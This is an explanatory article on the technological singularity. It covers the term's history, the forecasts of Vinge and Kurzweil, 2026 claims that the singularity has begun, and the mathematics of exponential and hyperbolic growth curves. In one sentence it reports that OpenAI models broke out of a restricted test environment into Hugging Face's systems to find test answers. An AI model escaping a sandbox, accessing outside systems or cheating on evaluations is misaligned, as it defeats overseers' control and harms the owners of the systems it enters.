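# Growth curves, vertical asymptotes and the disputed date of a technological singularity

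## What a technological singularity is, and how growth curves are described

A technological singularity is a predicted period, or in some accounts a single event, in which technology advances too fast for people to follow. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will bring it about, usually because they expect machines to help design better ones. Proposed dates range from 2026 to the 2050s, and some heads of technology companies say it has already started.

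The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes it as a point at which a graphed equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful results. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. A few of the proposed dates for a technological singularity are, as the name suggests, dates at which some growth curve becomes infinite, but most are not, including the best-known one, Ray Kurzweil's 2045. Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and futurist, extended a curve that stays finite at every date and chose the height at which he thought it would transform human life.

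### Growth rates, doubling times and the logarithmic scale

The growth rate of a quantity, written g, is its increase per unit of time divided by its present size. An economy that produces 100 units one year and 103 the next is growing at 3% a year. If g stays constant, growth is exponential and the quantity follows y(t) = y₀·e^(gt), where y₀ is the starting size, t is the time elapsed and e is about 2.718. The quantity then takes the same time to double whatever its size. The doubling time is about 0.69/g (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), or about 23 years at 3%. The yearly increase grows in proportion to the quantity's size, from 3 units at a size of 100 to 6 units at 200.

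Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, used the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, as an example. The network grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in one year, then to 40,000 and 80,000, and hardly anyone outside a small technical community noticed. Ten years later it grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million, and everyone noticed. Ten yearly doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so both periods lie on the same exponential curve, which doubles every year.

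On an ordinary chart tall enough for 80 million nodes, the network of 80,000 is a thousandth of the way up, and the line seems to lie flat for years and then shoot upwards. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10,000 to 20,000 is as tall as the step from 10 million to 20 million. The whole record becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. The line bends downward when the growth rate falls and upward when it rises. Kurzweil set two conditions for extending a straight line into the future. The chart must have a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, and the technologies behind the trend must not reach their limits.

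A vertical asymptote is a date at which a curve goes to infinity, passing every finite level before then. An exponential curve has none, because its value is finite at every date.

### The word from von Neumann to Kurzweil

The first known use of "singularity" for human history is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and he gave no date for the conversation and mentioned neither a growth curve nor a thinking machine. In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles neither on a finite value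 nor on infinity. This definition fits a breakdown of prediction better than a curve shooting upward, though nothing shows that Ulam meant the term so strictly.

The idea of machines that design better machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He declined to guess what principles the later machines would use.

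Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to Good's machines. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes his recollection that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It also includes a passage from his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, in which he expected that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and compared what would follow to the centre of a black hole. His concern was partly professional, because he thought a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

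Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might arise in four ways, which were in a computer, in a large network together with its users, through close links between people and computers, or by biological improvement of the human mind. He called this event a singularity because "our old models must be discarded" when it comes. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge argued, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb.

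Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the term to a general readership and moved the emphasis back to speed. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Superhuman machines are a large part of his account, but he based the definition on the pace of change. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised his use of exponential growth, Kurzweil replied that his singularity did not involve infinity. He was comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, where densities are very large but finite.

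In the same reply, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with another passage, quoted by Mises Wire, in which he calls the singularity the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. An exponential has no such phase. How steep it looks depends on the chart's scale, and extending the chart by twenty years moves the apparent upturn later too. The shape of the curve therefore cannot be used to date the singularity. He answered that the consequences of growth become explosive once it reaches "transformative levels", but someone still has to decide which levels count as transformative.

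### Four senses of the word, and Sandberg's nine

By 2005, "singularity" could mean a curve that goes to infinity, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, an intelligence explosion, or a period of very fast change. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest classification, with nine meanings from the literature lettered A to I.

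| Sandberg's meaning | What happens | Nearest of the four senses |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Very fast change |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next technology | Very fast change |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Intelligence explosion |
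| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human intelligence comes into being | Intelligence explosion |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable | Horizon |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example one in which AI succeeds humanity | None |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | None |
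| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration turns into slowing | None |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress goes to infinity in a finite time | Curve that goes to infinity |

Infinite progress is the only entry that matches the mathematical meaning, and Sandberg thought few people, if any, found it plausible. He named one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise doubted that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Researchers who work with equations that have a vertical asymptote typically expect events to depart from the curve before the asymptote date. Sandberg complained that the name had still encouraged critics to dismiss every kind of technological singularity as physically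 impossible. The inflexion point is close to the opposite of infinite progress, since on that reading the singularity is when change begins to slow.

Sandberg saw three main groupings in his list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, had divided the field in the same way and asked whether the three are compatible. Their modest versions are: technological change feeds on itself, minds smarter than ours would make a very strange world, and such minds could go on to improve themselves. The bold versions conflict. The bold horizon thesis rules out extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. Such a forecast also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after minds that run at the speed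 of transistors have taken over the research, which contradicts the bold version of the intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky illustrated the horizon with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. The example leaves room for some prediction. A weak player could not have named Deep Blue's next move but could have forecast, with some confidence, that it would beat him. Kurzweil, who used the event horizon as a metaphor, similarly held that people can reason about life beyond it even though they cannot see it clearly.

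The choice of sense also affects what evidence is relevant to a date. A forecaster who works from historical data has to assume that the singularity will grow out of a large process already under way. Sandberg concluded that such data can probably neither support nor undermine an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Long records of population or output are relevant to accelerating change, but they contain very little about what happens once machines can design machines, because they include no precedent for it.

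### "We are in the Singularity"

These distinctions were nearly twenty years old when the word returned to the news in July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. On 22 July Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used almost the same words in a podcast released three days later.

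News organisations reporting Altman's claim explained the singularity differently. ABC7 News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, described it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Khaleej Times, in *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), described it as the point at which progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it. Altman's own account fits neither definition very well. According to The Indian Express, in *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described a period of very fast change along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. He had been more careful about self-improvement in a June 2025 essay. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Altman wrote there of a "larval version" of it, which he distinguished from an AI system that updates its own code without human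 help.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, objected that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and argued that none had been met. Technology has not escaped human control, he argued, because people can still switch it off, and nobody has merged with a computer in the way Kurzweil describes. He also thought people could still see ahead, though he offered little support for this beyond his own judgement. For Good's definition, he listed ten things that an AI as capable as the best humans should be able to do, and credited current systems with at most two. His complaint about definitions is fair, and his criteria for control and for Good's machine can at least be checked. But he left out the definition that requires only a period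 of very fast change, which is the closest to what Altman had described and the easiest to satisfy.

Other researchers answered Altman using one or another of the older senses of "singularity". "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in a comment that Shivam quotes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the black hole comparison and suggested that people falling into one may be unable to tell from inside when they cross the boundary. He saw only the "first stirrings" of machines that improve themselves, since present systems do not keep learning as they work. Shivam regards self-improvement as the one threshold that observers could in principle check, because a system either improves itself or does not. Ord's usage makes that threshold less sharp, because he counts as self-improvement everything from a process in which humans still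 do almost all the work to one in which AI does all of it. That range has no obvious point at which to announce that the singularity has arrived.

In August the payments company Stripe told investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January 2026. TechSpot (2026) quotes Stripe as conceding that "singularity" is "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" and saying "we decided" on the date. Axios (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Stripe meant a major inflection point in long-term trends. In mathematics an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends, and in Sandberg's list it is the moment when progress begins to slow. Stripe, whose revenue had just risen 41% in a year, presumably meant that progress was speeding up.

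## Exponential growth and the dates of Vinge and Kurzweil

Kurzweil announced a turning point in a growth curve before Stripe did. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, labels the "knee of the curve" on a chart. This is the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, shortly afterwards, explosive. Kurzweil wrote that technology was just beginning to reach it.

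### Why an exponential has no knee

A quantity that doubles every year was a tenth of its present size 3.3 years ago, because 3.3 doublings multiply a number by ten. On an ordinary chart that ends today, all earlier values fall in the bottom tenth, and the line seems to turn upwards about three years before the right-hand edge. If the chart is redrawn to end twenty years later, the final value is about a million times larger, the old upturn looks flat, and a new one appears about three years before the new edge.

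Since e^(g(t+a)) = e^(ga)·e^(gt), moving *a* years along the curve multiplies every height by the same constant, e^(ga). Any ten years of the curve therefore have the same shape as any other ten, apart from the vertical scale.

The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) raised this objection in the month Kurzweil's book came out. It added that people at any date will think the knee has just occurred, because it always appears near the right-hand edge of the graph. Kurzweil's later writing supports this. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he wrote that "we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s, more than fifteen years after the knee of 2005.

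An S-curve has something like a knee where it starts to fall away from the exponential it has been following. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, read Kurzweil's knee this way and concluded that growth after it could be only about ten times the growth before it. If the knee came in 2005, this was far too low for computing per dollar, since by Kurzweil's reckoning a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did then.

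### Kurzweil's law and doubly exponential growth

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that computing power per dollar had grown faster than exponentially. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. On a logarithmic scale, the points curved upwards. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. He interpreted this as doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of the quantity itself grows exponentially and the doubling time keeps shrinking.

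Kurzweil attributes this growth to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. An evolutionary process, whether in biology or technology, uses the products of one stage to make the next, so its speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which produces the second exponential. Each method follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving, but another then replaces it. Kurzweil counted Moore's law as the fifth method in computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. Four past changes of method are fair evidence that another will come, but weaker evidence that it will come without delay.

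His formula for the twentieth-century record, slightly simplified, is

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's doubly exponential formula gives one hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900, about 2.5 billion in 2000 and roughly 10^58 in 2100. Doubly exponential growth overtakes every exponential but has no vertical asymptote, so the formula gives a finite number for every year. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, Kurzweil rejected equations that do reach infinity because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential.

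The data since then fit the formula badly. It implies nearly 18 doublings between 2005 and 2023, a gain of about 220,000-fold. Kurzweil reports an 11,200-fold gain, which is 13.5 doublings, or one every sixteen months, the pace he also gives elsewhere in the 2024 book. The doubling time has therefore lengthened since 2001, although his formula predicted that it would shrink to less than a year. His new chart, covering 1939 to 2023, shows what he describes as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth.

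### How a chosen level becomes a date

A curve without an asymptote yields a date only for a level that someone has chosen. Let y be the present value of the quantity, T its doubling time and L the chosen level. At a later date t the quantity will be y × 2^((t − now)/T). Setting this equal to L and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the threshold date:

t = now + T × log2(L/y)

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, put the fastest supercomputers of the day at 10^14 cps and the human brain at 10^16, a gap of a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. With one doubling a year, supercomputers would match the brain in 2011 or 2012, a little later than his own "around the end of this decade". If matching the brain takes ten times as much, 10^17 cps, the gap becomes 10 doublings and the date becomes 2015. A tenfold error in the level shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, however distant the level is. That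 is 3.3 years if the quantity doubles every year, and 4.4 years if it doubles every sixteen months.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that, because computing power grows exponentially, his dates would shift by only a few years even if estimates of the brain's capacity were wrong by orders of magnitude. He halved his figure for the brain between the 2001 essay and the 2005 appendix, from 2 × 10^16 to 10^16, and every date that appears in both stayed the same.

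Errors in the doubling time matter more, because their effect grows with distance. A billionfold gap is about 30 doublings, which take 30 years at one a year, 40 years at one every sixteen months and 60 years at one every two years. The date of reaching a distant threshold therefore depends far more on whether the growth rate continues than on the exact level of the threshold.

### Vinge's thirty years and his window

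In his 1993 paper, Vinge argued from the same kind of trend without calculating a date from it. Three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended largely on better computer hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely on that basis, he believed that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

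For the level, he could draw on a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, whose participants disagreed about the power of the brain:

- A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of it, a gap of 10 doublings.
- Most accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match it in ten to forty years, which means between 2002 and 2032.
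- Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, and that the gap might be as wide as ten orders of magnitude, or 33 doublings.

The majority's range nearly coincides with Vinge's window. Vinge thought that if the third group was right, there might never be a singularity, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further hardware progress. Performance curves would then begin to level off in the early 2000s. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

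The thirty years ran out in March 2023, and nobody had by then created an intelligence greater than human intelligence. Vinge had predicted its creation in the body of the paper, so that prediction failed. In the abstract he predicted only "the technological means" to create it, and it would be hard to prove that the means were missing in 2023.

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is still open in December 2026, and he was right that the singularity would not happen before 2005. If Musk and Altman were right that it has begun, it would have arrived inside the window, but they were describing very fast progress, whereas Vinge's test was superhuman intelligence. Present AI systems outdo the best people at some intellectual tasks and fall short at others. Vinge said that a levelling off in computing would be a sign of failure. Computing per dollar has grown more slowly since 2005 than Kurzweil projected,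 but it has not levelled off.

Vinge had grown more cautious by the time the window opened in 2005. In a talk that year, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future without a catastrophe (Vinge, 2005).

### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil's earlier date, 2029, is for AI that matches human intelligence. He has given this date since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His criterion is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges exchanging text messages with it and with people cannot tell which is which. To reach the date, he estimated when hardware would be powerful enough and allowed time for software development.

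For the hardware part of his forecast, Kurzweil first estimated the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second (cps) per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 cps. He later settled on 10^16 cps, the top of a range that began at 10^14. He had derived that range by four methods, all starting from working simulations of parts of the brain. In his 2005 texts, he predicted that $1,000 would first buy 10^16 cps in 2020 or 2023.

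Kurzweil looked to neuroscience for the software, and thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He therefore expected both hardware and software to be ready by the end of that decade. He did not use a formula to calculate the gap between the hardware date and 2029.

Popular accounts sometimes misstate the computing power behind Kurzweil's forecast. In *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics article that a Croatian newspaper reprinted in November, Orf (2026) writes that Kurzweil derived 2029 from technology capable of a trillion operations a second. That is one ten-thousandth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, and on his fitted curve $1,000 would have bought that much computing power by about 2010.

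### Kurzweil's 2045

The date for the singularity itself depends on a different quantity, the computing capacity that the world produces in a year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the book's argument. According to this argument, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computation, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year's new machines will add at least 10^26 cps. Ten billion people with 10^16 cps each also have a total of 10^26 cps, so each year's new machines will match the computing capacity of all humanity.

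Kurzweil did not call that the singularity, because he judged that it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He chose a level a billion times higher. He estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps, so a billion such purchases will provide 10^35 cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. This gave him 2045. In the appendix to the same book, he estimates that $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps in about 2049, so the choice of 2045 over a neighbouring year means little.

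The slower growth since 2005 and the choice of level both matter much more. The fitted curve gives about 5 × 10^10 cps per $1,000 for 2005, and an 11,200-fold gain brings that to roughly 5 × 10^14 in 2023. The last column below applies the threshold formula from the 2023 value, with a constant doubling time of sixteen months.

| Level | cps per $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | Date at sixteen months per doubling |
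|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 10^16 | 2023 | 2029 |
| One human brain for one cent | 10^21 | 2037 | 2051 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 10^26 | 2049 | 2073 |
| All human brains for one cent | 10^31 | 2059 | 2095 |

The recalculated dates are rough because they assume that the fitted curve was right for 2005. Ten times more spending on computers would bring the billionfold level forward by 4.4 years, from 2073 to about 2069. The delay in the top row would not necessarily delay human-level AI, because a company can spend far more than $1,000 on a machine. But the 2005 calculation that gave 2045 depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink, and it has lengthened since 2005.

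Kurzweil has kept both dates nevertheless. In the 2024 book he repeated 2029 and 2045 and wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". NZ Herald reports that in an interview the same year he pointed to a line showing 85 years of growth in computing per dollar and said it put the singularity only 20 years away. La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) and Orf's article still give 2029 and 2045 as his dates.

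Kurzweil has changed the level of intelligence he expects by 2045. In 2005 he wrote of machine intelligence "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". In 2024 he wrote that people will extend their own minds "many millions-fold by 2045" by connecting them to computers. The first figure measured the world's yearly production and the second does not, so they are not directly comparable, but the new level is easier to reach. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 in 2045 would buy about 5 × 10^19 calculations per second (cps). A million times the capacity of one brain would then cost about $200,000 if a brain performs 10^16 cps, and about $2,000 if it performs 10^14, the bottom of his old range. On the lower estimate, 2045 is a defensible date for the new level.

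*The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reposts Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The comparison does not quite fit Kurzweil, whose predicted date of 2045 was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away in 2026.

### Whether the level means anything

AI Impacts objects that the billionfold level is arbitrary. It is unclear why machines that match all of humanity every year would fail to transform the world in the early 2030s, while machines a billion times more powerful would do so in the 2040s. The higher figure makes some sense as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. Kurzweil's answer to Kelly left open which level matters. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the level, a tenfold error shifts it only slightly, but going from parity to a billionfold lead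 takes 30 doublings, or 40 years at the present pace.

Another objection is that computing power is not intelligence. Kurzweil agreed from the start that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He argued that the brain proves the software can exist, and that researchers can copy its principles. He said that brain-scanning tools were doubling their resolution every year and that scientists had already simulated a couple of dozen brain regions. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly small because the genome contains it. He put the compressed genome at 23 million bytes in an essay republished in a 2020 collection (Kurzweil 2020), and at 30 to 100 million in his 2006 reply to Kelly.

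The size of a design tells us little about how long people will take to understand it. Kurzweil himself also says that the brain organises itself after birth through contact with a complicated world, and that the genome does not contain what the brain learns there. AI Impacts adds that he never converted the growth of brain science into years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready on time.

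In his 2005 talk, Vinge imagined that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential hardware growth would then bring only linear gains in software, and threshold dates would be much less reliable. A tenfold error in the required software level would multiply the whole wait by roughly ten, whereas a tenfold error in a required hardware level adds only 3.3 doubling times to the wait.

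The AI systems of the 2020s are large artificial neural networks that were not derived from brain scans. Kurzweil recounts in the 2024 book that researchers had simple neural networks in the 1960s but could not use them at scale until the mid-2010s, when computing and training data became cheap enough. Computing per dollar had by then grown about 2.8 billion times since 1969. This history supports his belief that cheaper hardware leads to more intelligent machines, even without the brain models he had expected to need. It also makes his level of 10^16 calculations per second harder to interpret, because that figure estimates the computation needed to run a mind and leaves out the computation needed to train one.

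## Hyperbolic growth and the vertical asymptote

Kurzweil had to choose a level because an exponential curve does not single out a date. A curve with a vertical asymptote passes every level by a specific date. Such curves arise when a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger.

The usual equation for them is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the quantity, dy/dt is its increase per unit of time, s is a positive constant that scales the increase, and B is the feedback exponent. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied this kind of equation to world population in 1960, and *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses the form above. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles.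 At B = 0.55, doubling the quantity raises the growth rate by 46%, for example from 3% to 4.4%. At B = 0.1, the increase is only 7%.

A positive B also implies that members of a population speed up one another's growth. If the population were split into two halves that never met, the halves would grow at a lower rate than the whole, whereas an exponentially growing population would grow at the same rate either way. Von Foerster's group suggested that people have this effect by copying innovations.

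### Solving the equation for its date

To find y at each date, collect everything that involves y on one side:

y^(−(1+B)) dy = s dt

Integrating from the starting size y₀ at time 0 to the size y at time t gives

(y₀^(−B) − y^(−B)) / B = s·t

and rearranging gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The left-hand side gets smaller as y gets larger, and the right-hand side falls by the same amount, s·B, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero at a finite date. When y^(−B) reaches zero, y is infinite. This happens at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), and since s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the result simplifies to

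time left to the asymptote = 1 / (B × present growth rate)

The starting date was arbitrary, so the formula holds at any date with that date's growth rate. For something growing at 3% a year, the asymptote is 33 years away if B = 1, 61 years away if B = 0.55 and 333 years away if B = 0.1. If B = 0, the formula divides by zero and there is no asymptote. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, for gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, over the period since 10,000 BCE.

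When B = 1, y^(−B) is 1/y, so a chart of 1/y shows this kind of growth as a straight line that falls to zero at the asymptote date, much as a logarithmic scale straightens an exponential. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that physicists often plot reciprocals this way when they study phase transitions, and that he knew of no demographic paper that had done so.

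The reciprocal of the growth rate also falls in a straight line, by B each year, for any value of B. At 3% growth, the reciprocal is 33.3. If B = 1, it falls to 23.3 after ten years, 13.3 after twenty and 3.3 after thirty, which correspond to growth rates of 4.3%, 7.5% and 30%. Growth speeds up only modestly for two decades, then exceeds any rate in the historical record of the world economy.

### Why doublings crowd together

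The time left before the asymptote is 1/(B·s·y^B). When y doubles, the time left falls to 2^(−B) of its previous value, so each doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−B) of the time remaining. That fraction is 50% when B = 1, 32% when B = 0.55 and 7% when B = 0.1. Because each doubling takes the same fraction of the time remaining, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

Slate Star Codex's *1960* illustrates the case B = 1 with a simplified world of 100 million people in the year 1. The population first doubles in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250, and so on. It reaches 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500 and 1.6 billion in 1875. Since 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … adds up to 2,000, the population becomes infinite around the year 2000. It reaches about 100 billion after ten doublings, only two years earlier.

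The table shows how a quantity that now grows at 3% a year would develop under different values of B.

| B | First doubling takes | Years until 1,000 times present size | Years until a billion times present size | Years until the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 years | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.55 | 19 years | 59 | 61 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 22 years | 166 | 291 | 333 |
| 0 | 23 years | 230 | 691 | Never |

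On Kurzweil's exponential curve, the date depended heavily on which level he called decisive. A hyperbolic curve with B = 1 reaches a thousand times its present height twelve days before the asymptote and a billion times its present height one second before, so a forecaster who trusts it hardly needs to choose a level. At B = 0.1, the choice between those two levels still changes the date by more than a century.

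The estimated time to the asymptote is inversely proportional to both B and the growth rate, so an error in either one changes the date. If the quantity is growing at 2% instead of 3%, the asymptote for B = 1 is 50 years away instead of 33. If growth stays at 3% instead of accelerating as the equation requires, the estimated asymptote will always be 33 years away.

The first column of durations also shows why B is hard to estimate from a short record. The first doubling takes 17 years at B = 1 and 23 years at B = 0, and much of that difference arises towards the end of the period.

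### How small a feedback is enough

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that merely raising an exponent from 1 to 2 turned an exponential into a curve with an asymptote. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then tried the exponents in between. He wrote B as 1/n and set both s and the starting size to 1, which gives

y = (n/(n − t))^n

The asymptote is at t = n. With B = 0.01 it comes at time 100, and with B = 0.001 at time 1,000. As n grows, the asymptote moves further away, but the formula becomes the exponential e^t, which has no asymptote, only in the limit where n is infinite. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) states the general rule that there is an asymptote if the growth rate rises as any positive power of the size, however small.

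Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case of this equation because it requires B to be exactly zero. If B is slightly negative, the growth rate falls as the quantity grows, and the curve eventually drops below every exponential. This argument assumes that the growth rate is a power of the quantity, which may not be true.

Writers also use "hyperbolic" in two ways. Some reserve it for B = 1, where the graph is the ordinary hyperbola 1/x, and others apply it to every B above 0. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complains that the paper shifts between the two, so readers might take evidence against B = 1 as evidence against an asymptote. The commenter, whose own estimate of B for world output is also about 0.55, points out that an asymptote requires only B > 0.

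### A test for any growth law

Suppose that the yearly increase depends on the size in some other way, dy/dt = f(y). Climbing a small distance dy at speed f(y) takes the time dy/f(y). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to go from the starting size to any larger size Y:

time to reach Y = ∫ dy/f(y), taken from y₀ to Y

If this total approaches a finite limit as Y increases, the curve goes to infinity at that limit. If the total grows without limit, the curve has no vertical asymptote. For the curve to go to infinity, f must also be positive at every size from y₀ upwards, because if f falls to zero at some size, the curve levels off there.

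Two examples, both starting from y = e so that the natural logarithm of y begins at 1, show how the test works. For f = y, the time to reach Y is log Y − 1. Reaching 10^100 takes 229 units of time, and the time grows without limit as Y increases, so exponential growth has no asymptote. For f = y·log y, growth is doubly exponential and the time to reach Y is log(log Y). Reaching 10^100 takes only 5.4 units, and reaching a one followed by a million zeros takes 14.7, but this time also grows without limit, so there is still no asymptote.

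For f = y·(log y)², the time to grow from y = e to y = Y is 1 − 1/log Y. This is always less than 1, so the curve goes to infinity at time 1. For f = y², which is the case B = 1, the time is 1/e − 1/Y, and the asymptote is at 1/e, or about 0.37.

Counting doublings gives a rough sense of where the boundary lies. Under f = y·log y, the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings so far, so successive doubling times are roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit. Squaring the logarithm changes the proportions to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64.

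The table below gives some of the growth laws listed in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It shows the shape of each curve without constants, and u is the time left to the asymptote.

| Law for dy/dt | B | Shape of the curve | Asymptote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | −1 | t | No |
| √y | −0.5 | t² | No |
| y | 0 | e^t | No |
| y·log y | none | e^(e^t) | No |
| y·log y·log(log y) | none | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
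| y·(log y)² | none | e^(1/u) | Yes |
| y^1.001 | 0.001 | 1/u^1000 | Yes |
| y² | 1 | 1/u | Yes |
| y³ | 2 | 1/√u | Yes |
| e^y | none | −log u | Yes |

The rows without a value of B do not follow a power law, and two of them lie between the exponential and the hyperbolic laws. These two curves are super-exponential, meaning that their growth rate rises without limit and they overtake every exponential, but they stay finite at every date. Ord shows that the list can go on forever, with one more logarithm producing a quadruple exponential and the next a quintuple exponential. At any point in the list, raising the last logarithm to a power slightly above 1 brings the asymptote back. Moravec found the same pattern in his equations in 2003.

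Ord thinks growth proportional to y·log y could arise when the two factors have different causes. For example, y could be the number of AI researchers, each contributing in proportion to log y because they learn a little from one another. Their total contribution would then be proportional to y·log y. Kurzweil had defended the same law on similar grounds in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. If y is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, in units of 10^−11, his formula for twentieth-century computing follows this law with a constant of about 1.2% a year.

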